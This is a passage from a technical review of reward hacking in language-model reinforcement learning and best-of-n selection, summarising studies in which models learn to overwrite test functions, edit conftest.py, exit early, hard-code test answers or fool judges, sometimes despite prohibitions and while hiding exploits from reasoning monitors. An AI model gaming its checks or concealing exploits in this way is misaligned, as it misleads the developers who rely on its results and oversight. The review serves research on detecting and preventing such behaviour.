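EleutherAI tried many variants of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It used roughly 750 programming problems covering 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. Every problem included a hint disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, but the models still learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

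One likely reason a smaller Qwen 3 model found the run_tests() loophole so quickly is that replacing run_tests() works on every problem. If EleutherAI's exploits are spread evenly, each one works on about one problem in 26, so reinforcing it earns little reward on other problems. To exploit those too, the policy would have to learn a general habit of looking for flaws.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models generalise poorly in this way, and its fine-tuning results support this. It trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, both found about 35%. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

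Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied a much simpler exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers. One judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. Yet a run against this judge produced only five such empty or formulaic answers in 76,800 rollouts, and the model never began to exploit the judge regularly.

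The untrained model wrote answers of this kind in only 19 of 174,760 samples, or about one every 36 steps at 256 rollouts per step. Lyu and colleagues artificially raised the rate in other runs, and the policy produced between 234 and 804 rewarded copies before exploitation set in. At the natural rate, producing 234 copies would take more than 8,000 steps, even if the judge accepted all of them. Reinforcement would make these answers more frequent and reduce the number of steps needed, but a run of 300 steps was probably still far too short.

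| Experiment | What pointed to the exploit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | The prompt named the test function | Exploits outnumbered correct programs after 80 to 100 steps |
| Beigi and colleagues | Only the programming problem | Exploit rate near 65% |
| Khalifa and colleagues | The model could see and change the checking code | Two of eight models learned to exploit |
| EleutherAI | A disguised hint in every problem | Very slow learning, if any |
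| Lyu and colleagues, natural rate | Only the mathematics problem | No exploitation in 300 steps |

More help did not reliably lead to more exploitation. Exploitation seems to have depended more on how often the untrained model produced the exploit and how many problems the exploit worked on. But the experiments also differ in model, task and reward, so comparing them can't separate these causes.

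### Knowledge from prompts and documents

Because models don't reliably find exploits on their own, some researchers tell them about the exploits. Anthropic did this for *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study of how learning to exploit tests affects a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. The team either described the exploits in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents about them.

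Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, consider the document method realistic because texts about reward hacks could easily end up in pretraining data and may already have. However, the method tests only whether a policy will use an exploit it has been taught about once the exploit earns reward, not whether it would find one unaided.

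Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models because they had no access to Anthropic's models or training environments. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. In the prompted version, the system prompt described the exploits but told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway, at most of the KL penalties tested.

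In the document version, each model first trained on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that described the exploits. The models learned the facts, but this training alone mostly did not make them more inclined to exploit. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to exploit in both runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt also described the exploits, all four models learned to exploit.

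A model can know about an exploit without producing it. GPT-OSS apparently knew the exploits but rarely or never tried them unless prompted. Its difference from Olmo may not be due to model family, though. The Olmo models had not had any post-training, whereas the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's, which may have discouraged such behaviour.

Hu and colleagues found exploitation with both methods in four other models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their prompts ranged from requesting the exploits to prohibiting them, and a prohibition delayed and reduced exploitation without preventing it. In Prime Intellect's earlier result, forbidding metals sped up the spread of "silver" compared with giving no message at all. The two results are compatible because all of Hu and colleagues' prompts described the exploits. A prompt that forbids an exploit also mentions it, so it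 can lead to more exploitation than a prompt that leaves it out, but less than one that requests it.

In the document version, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B came to exploit the evaluator mostly by ending the process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used conftest.py. The Qwen models also hard-coded answers to test cases, which was not among the three exploits in the documents. Even the stricter evaluator that Hu and colleagues used to detect cheating passed these programs.

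Hu and colleagues' results are in some tension with those of Beigi and colleagues, who found heavy exploitation without documents or hints. Hu and colleagues also trained agents with reinforcement learning but no documents, then showed these agents' code to other models. The other models copied almost no exploits from the code, which suggests, though only indirectly, that it contained few. The rewards also differed, since Beigi and colleagues gave partial credit for each test passed, while Hu and colleagues rewarded only a full pass on problems they had selected for difficulty. Both studies used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, so counting how often the untrained model writes each exploit in the two environments would help explain the difference.

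### A few cheating examples in the fine-tuning data

A model can also learn exploits from demonstrations that nobody meant to include. To prepare models for Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini could not solve a problem, it occasionally changed the checking code or returned a fixed "True". The team kept every solution that passed the check, as developers commonly do. Of the 15,599 solutions it kept, about 190 (1.2%) were cheats.

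They then took the models that had not learned to exploit on their own, fine-tuned them on this data, and trained them with reinforcement learning. All started with an exploit rate near zero. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached 80 to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

About 190 examples of cheating in the data were enough to change the outcome of the whole run. When the team removed them and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, exploitation stayed near zero and the rate of correct solutions reached about 78%, the highest in any of their conditions with this model.

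The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. In another test with 2,000 examples, 100 cheats (5%) were enough for Llama-3.2-3B to reach an exploit rate of about 80%. The same model had stayed below 20% with the earlier 190 cheats among 15,599 examples (1.2%). Supervised fine-tuning pulls the policy's rate of cheating towards the share of cheats in the data, as in the earlier median example, and reinforcement learning starts from the resulting rate.

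The examples also determined which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no demonstrations, changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B overwrote the checking function in almost every exploit it produced.

### Predicting which exploit comes first

An exploit must be both sampled and accepted before training can reinforce it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure,

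$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,f,$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat p$ is the exploit's estimated baseline rate, and $f$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Exposure is the number of rewarded copies to expect per step at the start. An exploit that makes up 2% of outputs and gets past the judge half the time has an exposure of 2.56 at 256 rollouts per step.

To test the measure, they added 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer to the fine-tuning data, at shares of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% each. They rotated the shares between runs so that an answer's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. Acceptance alone predicted the first exploit in 6 of the 12 runs, and the baseline rate alone in 2.

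The 14 answer types together made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more contamination than a developer would normally expect. Six further runs used only two types, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the data and were chosen so that one was more common and the other more widely accepted. Exposure again predicted the first exploit in every run. In two of these runs, the type exploited first was slightly less common than the other, but the judge accepted it about three times as often.

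The time to onset was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, with a fitted exponent of −1.03. The one-parameter policy from earlier gives the same relationship when an exploit appears less than once per group. These runs met that condition, since they used groups of 8, and the lowest exposure that led to exploitation, 1.92, corresponds to about 0.06 rewarded copies per group.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, even though some exploits had an exposure of up to 9.4 on easy ones. This agrees with the earlier evidence that exploits spread faster when the model can't do the intended task.

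At the opposite extreme, the exploit is already common when reinforcement learning begins. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the evaluator initially accepted 69.5% of a fine-tuned model's test answers, although only 30.5% were correct. After the model had trained on just 320 responses, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of its test answers and only 2.2% were correct.

### Do early exploits happen by accident?

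A policy can produce its first exploit without reasoning about cheating. In its study of rare exploits, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on some exploit types and tested it on others. To see whether the model had reasoned about cheating, it searched the model's reasoning before each successful exploit for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Training checkpoint | Exploits found | Share with no such words |
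|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% |

EleutherAI concludes that early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, and that later ones looked deliberate. The first row is based on only four cases (three out of four), but the fall from 62.5% to 16.7% is hard to attribute to chance. The training was supervised fine-tuning on exploits, so it is uncertain whether reinforcement learning would produce the same sequence.

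Results from Beigi and colleagues suggest that a language model can learn to recognize exploits as incorrect during reinforcement learning. They asked checkpoints from a training run to assess a fixed set of exploits. At step 40, the model presented 82% of them as correct solutions in its reasoning and acknowledged 11% as incorrect. By step 200, it presented 14% as correct and acknowledged 74% as incorrect.

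However, the absence of suspicious words in a model's written reasoning does not prove that an exploit was accidental. In the document version of Hu and colleagues' experiment, the trained Llama and Gemma models regularly exploited the tests, but their written reasoning hid or disguised nearly all of the exploits, so a search for suspicious words would have missed many of them.

Beigi and colleagues tried to measure the change more directly. They showed each checkpoint a set of exploit programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two judge models rated the answers from 0 to 5. Their PRIME score is the share of exploits for which all three ratings were at least 4, and it measures how well the model can describe the gap between the proxy score and the true score.

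The PRIME score passed 0.35 near step 124, and the exploit rate passed 25% near step 164. The 40-step lead depends on the thresholds chosen, though Beigi and colleagues report the same order for nearby values. A better comparison is among checkpoints that still exploited less than 5% of the time. Twenty steps later, the exploit rate was 37% for those with the highest PRIME scores and 5% for those with the lowest.

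Both quantities rise during training, so a high PRIME score may partly reflect a later checkpoint. But there is some causal evidence, because removing the directions associated with PRIME from the model's internal activations lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points, with little loss of coding accuracy outside the environment. The removal also caused more ordinary failures, so it did not turn exploits into correct programs.

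OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without being specially prompted to do so. Such reasoning could speed up the search for exploits, because the model would try outputs suited to its particular evaluator instead of relying on chance.

### Penalties from a monitor

Developers can run a detector during training and subtract reward from the rollouts it flags. In *Steering RL Training*, a perfect detector kept exploitation near 0%, and the model became better at coding than one trained without the loophole. When artificial errors reduced the detector's accuracy to 90%, average exploitation rose to 15%. At 70% accuracy, the penalties also hurt coding performance, probably because they often fell on programs that didn't use the exploit. A detector that reads the model's internal activations prevented exploitation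 entirely, even though it was only 80% accurate. Khalifa and colleagues found that penalties held exploitation below 20% while correct solutions kept improving, whereas prompts forbidding changes to the tests badly damaged performance on the task. But a penalty adds the detector's errors to the evaluator, and in some runs in *Steering RL Training* the model learned to exploit them. According to Hu and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found that penalising what a model discloses can also teach it to hide its exploits.

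### Does reinforcement learning only amplify what the model can already do?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the evidence comes from *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on several mathematical benchmarks. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds.

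This can happen if training concentrates probability on some solutions and leaves almost none for others. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model has an 80% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5% and the trained model 56%. With 100 attempts, the base model scores 99% and the trained model 70%.

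*The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of solutions the base model could already produce. It also describes the opposing view that this pattern appears only where base models were already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially extend reasoning elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that the method encourages correct reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes reinforcement learning's contribution to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

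Pass@k can overstate a base model's reasoning ability, because with hundreds of attempts the model may reach the right answer through a wrong argument or a lucky guess. This weakness hardly matters for exploits, because a lucky exploit earns the same reward as a deliberate one, and training reinforces both.

When a behaviour is missing from a pass@256 test but common after training, reinforcement learning may have created it or may have amplified something the test was too small to catch. A model that fails all 256 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 1%, and a training run with tens of thousands of rollouts can produce behaviours a hundred times rarer than that.

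If reinforcement learning only amplifies behavior the starting model already shows, a developer could look for unknown flaws in the evaluator before training by drawing about as many samples from that model as the run will, then inspecting the outputs that pass. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples, about 5% of a run, to find every pattern that could win, but they had detectors for 14 known patterns. An unknown exploit looks like any other passing output, so someone would have to check many passing outputs by hand or with a better evaluator.

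Even then, the starting rates may change during training. Suppose an exploit needs two unusual choices, each with a probability of 0.1%. They occur together once in a million rollouts, so a check of the starting model will almost certainly miss them. If training makes the first choice common for some other reason, the exploit's rate rises to one in a thousand. Reinforcement learning would then find an exploit that the starting model almost never produced, even though every update only amplified something the policy had sampled.

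*Steering RL Training* reports a small drift of this kind. In one set of runs, a perfect detector removed every exploit before the update, so training never rewarded one. The exploit rate still rose slowly to 0.9%. The policy had kept writing its own test functions alongside correct programs. The detector let these responses through, and the habit moved the policy closer to the exploit.

A model can switch exploits during training. In three of Lyu and colleagues' two-pattern runs, the second pattern replaced the first, although its initial exposure was lower than that of any exploit in the main runs. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, the group's average score approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. A check of the starting model correctly predicted the first exploit but not the one that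 dominated at the end.

Developers of frontier models also face this problem, but they know far less about the flaws in their environments. Anthropic wrote in an assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. Its audits before release had not revealed how severe the misalignment was. The company is now working to fix or remove training environments that reward such behaviour.

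Fixing only some of the flaws may just redirect the policy to the others. Beigi and colleagues took a model with an exploit rate of about 40% and closed two of the three loopholes. Within 60 steps, the policy moved to whichever one remained, with exploit rates between 49% and 61%. When they switched to the true score instead, exploitation fell to 3%. But when they restored the flawed score after 80 steps, the exploit rate passed 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

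## How far does best-of-n selection reach into the evaluator's errors?

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ samples, can return exploits even though it never trains the model. Outputs that the evaluator overrates make up a larger share of what users receive than of what the model writes.

Best-of-n selection can make an output at most $n$ times as common as it is under the policy, because an output that the policy writes with probability $p$ appears among $n$ samples with probability at most $np$. With $n=1{,}000$, best-of-n returns a one-in-a-million exploit for at most one prompt in a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced.

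### How far selection moves the output distribution

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. To derive it, let $u$ be the share of the policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. If no outputs tie and no single output has a noticeable probability, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for one sample. For the best of $n$ samples, its density is $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

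$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 1.8 nats for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. After that, each doubling of $n$ adds about 0.7 nats.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound when some outputs are likely. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives each half the time. As $n$ grows, best-of-n soon returns the higher-scoring answer almost every time, and the KL divergence approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but never exceeds it.

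Ties also reduce the divergence, which limits selection with pass/fail tests. In the earlier example, 190 correct and 40 wrong programs out of 1,000 passed the tests. With enough samples, best-of-n returns a random passing program, so the divergence cannot exceed $\log(1000/230)$, about 1.5 nats. The returned program is wrong 17% of the time whether $n$ is 50 or 5,000. A reward model with finely graded scores has no such limit, so increasing $n$ keeps narrowing the selection to a smaller and stranger group of outputs.

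### What a high score is made of

Suppose the true score and the evaluator error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Their sum, the proxy score, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The highest of 1,000 standard normal numbers averages 3.24, so the highest proxy score among 1,000 outputs averages about 4.6. True score and error contribute equally to the variance, so the selected output has an expected true score of about 2.3 and an expected error of about 2.3. Selecting by true score would have given an expected true score of 3.24.

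Gao and colleagues give the general rule that, for normal distributions, the true score's share of the winning proxy score equals its share of the proxy's variance. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the best of 1,000 would have a proxy score of 7.2 and a true score of 1.4. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

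When the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, the selected sample is worse than it looks, but its true score still rises with $n$ on average. Such errors alone therefore can't explain cases where more samples make the results worse.

One possibility is a heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which closely resembles best-of-n with a large $n$. They assume that true score and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true score has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true score falls back to that of an ordinary output as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true score has no upper limit, the expected true score grows without bound. (The title refers to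 Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

The difference comes from how an output is most likely to reach a very high proxy score. If both parts are normal, a proxy score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a true score of 5 and an error of 5 as from a true score of 0 and an error of 10. If instead the error exceeds any value $x\ge1$ with probability $1/x^3$, an error above 10 has a probability of one in a thousand, while the true score and the error both exceed 5 in only about two of every billion outputs. Nearly every output that reaches 10 then does so because of a large error, and its true score is close to that of a random output. With this error distribution, the expected gain in true score is a little over 1 for $n=16$, about 0.4 for $n=1{,}000$ and about 0.04 for $n=1{,}000{,}000$.

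Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model and ambiguous for random strings of tokens. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, and using the best sequence in 1% of responses would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, although light-tailed scores do not strictly imply it. The reassuring results also depend on true score and error being independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably not the case in practice.

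A single flaw can do the same damage even if the evaluator's errors aren't heavy-tailed. Suppose the errors are normally distributed except for one exploit, which has a 0.001 probability of appearing in each sample, outscores every other output, and has only average true quality. Best-of-n returns the exploit whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 63% of the time with $n=1{,}000$.

| $n$ | KL divergence (formula) | True score with normal errors only | Chance that the exploit wins | True score with the exploit |
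|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A sample of 16,000 responses would contain about 16 copies of this exploit, which are easy to overlook in a histogram. Limiting the scores to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, but it would not help either if the exploit scores at the top of that range.

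### A reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall. Since human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" evaluator and treated its scores as true. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from GPT-3 models, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised against each proxy, by either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

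With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ under best-of-n selection and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ under reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the reinforcement learning curve to direct preference optimization. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

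The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, the gain is gone at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples. The decline is slow relative to the compute used because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement and the same amount of over-optimisation. Best-of-n only selects among whole outputs by score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change is unrelated to the score. For example, if training shifts word choice by 0.05 nats per token in ways that don't affect the score, a 200-token answer accumulates 10 nats of divergence, as much as best-of-60,000.

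A KL divergence of 10 nats does not mean the same amount of optimisation in best-of-n selection as in reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

The team attributes the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the fall, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The policy's size mattered little, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

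The design can reveal only disagreements between the proxy and the gold model. For instance, if both overrate confident answers, the measured true score goes up when it should go down.

### How much selection a dataset can support

In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far selection should go given the number of comparisons $M$ behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, responses have independent normal true scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes a random share $p$ of them relevant. No policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can then gain more than

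$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term in the minimum arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about any others. At best, the policy can pick the highest of the relevant responses it has information about, and the maximum of $n$ normally distributed values grows only as $\sqrt{\log n}$.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% as $M$ grows 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well. Both formulas fitted much better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$.

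The bound implies that $K$ should grow with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-n, $K$ is about $\log n-1$, so the number of samples should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer can't calculate $n$ from this, because $p$ is unknown and real reward models also generalise between similar responses.

The bound does not imply that performance falls, and its proof helps explain why. The proxy in the proof gives each response its expected true score given the comparisons, so a response with no data gets an average score. Selecting the response with the highest proxy score therefore can't lower the true score on average. But a real reward model sometimes gives a high score to a response unlike anything in its data, and best-of-n selects these responses.

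### Coverage and why large n can hurt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed the trade-off between finding good answers and finding errors. They measure *coverage*, which describes how well the original policy $\pi_0$ represents the outputs of some better policy $\pi^*$:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives one correct answer, and the original policy gives it 1% of the time, then $C=100$. A smaller $C$ means better coverage. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the average squared evaluator error on the original policy's outputs, and let scores lie between 0 and 1. Once $n$ is somewhat larger than $C$, the true score of best-of-n falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most about

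$$\frac{C\log(1/\epsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\epsilon^2},$$

up to a constant factor.

The first term shrinks because a larger set of samples is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make any output up to $n$ times as common. The average squared error on the selected outputs can therefore be up to $n\epsilon^2$, even if the evaluator is very accurate on typical outputs.

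With $C=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, the two terms balance at about 2,150 samples, where each is 0.046. At 100,000 samples the second term alone is 0.32. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $\sqrt{C\epsilon^2}$, which is 0.01 here. They also prove that best-of-n can't always achieve a shortfall of that order, even with the best choice of $n$.

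These are worst-case results. The team constructed problems in which the shortfall grows like the second term by placing the evaluator's errors on rare outputs. If the errors are elsewhere, performance may never decline. Best-of-n is also close to optimal when the better policy favours all good outputs about equally, relative to the original policy. Huang and colleagues suspect that this holds for mathematics problems where only the final answer counts.

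They propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It aims to return output $y$ with probability

$$\pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where the cut-off $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method estimates $\lambda$ from a batch of samples, and then accepts samples at random with a probability proportional to the second factor. Outputs below the cut-off never win, and above it an output's chance rises in proportion to how far it exceeds the cut-off.

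With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, this method makes no output more than about 20 times as common. An exploit with a probability of 0.1% would reach about 2%, even with a million samples. The KL-penalised optimum with the same $\beta$ allows a factor of up to $e^{20}$. The cap also limits rare good answers, and the method doesn't protect against exploits that the policy already produces often. The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage and the evaluator's error, which a developer usually doesn't know.

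Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the pessimistic method on mathematics and science questions, using a budget of 8,192 samples. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model called OASST lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The pessimistic method therefore helped most when the reward model was poor, mainly by preventing a loss of accuracy. The comparison favours the pessimistic method because these figures use its best value of $\beta$ but a fixed $n$ for best-of-n.

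### Choosing how hard to select

Khalaf and colleagues keep best-of-n but try to stop at its peak. Their procedure, HedgeTune, takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores and calculates the $n$ at which the expected true score stops rising. If $r^*(u)$ is the average true score at proxy rank $u$, this is where

$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

It can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of the $n$ samples with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat r}$. With $\lambda=0$ the choice is uniformly random, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n.

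In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true score at the top of the range. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, the best setting of soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from around 50 samples on. They also trained small reward models on noisy labels from a larger one. Tuning found the peak when the true score rose and then fell, but when the proxy was misleading throughout, the best choice was $\lambda=0$, which ignores the proxy.

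The procedure relies on a theorem that the expected true score, as a function of $n$, has at most one peak or one trough. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true score, but it needs a further condition. Suppose that outputs in the top 0.1% by proxy score are good, those in the rest of the top 10% are bad, those in the next 20% are good, and everything below is bad. The chance that best-of-n returns a good output is then

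$$1-0.999^n+0.9^n-0.7^n,$$

which is 43% for $n=5$, 5% for $n=50$ and 63% for $n=1{,}000$. The curve has both a peak and a trough, so a procedure that looks for the point where it is flat could stop at either. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the average true score itself rises and falls at most once as the proxy rank increases. In practice, it is safer to plot the whole curve.

HedgeTune also needs true scores, and at large $n$ it needs them for very rare outputs. With $n=1{,}000$, the result depends mostly on the top 0.1% of outputs, which is only ten of 10,000 calibration outputs. If an exploit doesn't appear among those ten, it can't affect the chosen setting. A setting that works for the calibration prompts may also be wrong for new ones.

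### Penalising unfamiliar answers

An April 2026 paper by Yu, Wu and Block, *From Curiosity to Caution*, lowers the scores of individual outputs that look unusual, whereas a curiosity bonus would raise them. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those, so selection subtracts a multiple of its prediction error from the proxy score.

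Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard has other kinds of reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K: peak accuracy, then at 512 samples | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
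| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the drop after the peak from 7.7 percentage points to 1.5 and also raised the peak. On the other two tests, ignoring the OASST reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. OASST was evidently so inaccurate on these tests that any use of it made the results worse.

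Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format for the final number, which ordinary answers usually follow. In another example, the reward model ranked a short, correct and properly formatted answer 976th, and the penalty moved it to first.

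The method assumes that unfamiliar answers are the ones the reward model misjudges. The predictor trains on the language model's own responses, so the method will treat an exploit that the model often writes as familiar. It may also reject a correct proof because the proof is unusual. The method also needs a predictor that does worse on unusual answers than on familiar ones. Larger predictors matched the features more closely but gave worse selections, presumably because they predicted unusual answers well too. Yu and colleagues prove that the method beats best-of-n in a simplified linear setting, under assumptions that they call somewhat strong.

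### When selected outputs become training data

Best-of-n doesn't change the model unless developers train on the outputs it selects. In *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, developers sample many outputs, keep the ones that score best and train the model to imitate them. *Expert iteration* repeats this process, sampling each new batch from the latest model. Huang and colleagues note that developers widely use best-of-n in training frontier models.

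Each round is ordinary supervised learning, which copies errors as often as they occur in the data, but selection has already made them more frequent there. If the model learns to imitate the best of $n$ perfectly, one sample from the new model is equivalent to the best of $n$ from the old one. The best of $n$ from the new model is then equivalent to the best of $n^2$ from the original, and after $k$ rounds a single sample is equivalent to the best of $n^k$.

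With $n=10$, the chance of getting the exploit that outscores everything else rises from 0.1% to 1% after one round, 10% after two, 63% after three and over 99.9% after four. These chances match those in the earlier table, but four rounds need only 40 samples per prompt instead of 10,000. Selection can make an output only so much more common in one round, but the increases compound, so repeated rounds can go as far as reinforcement learning.

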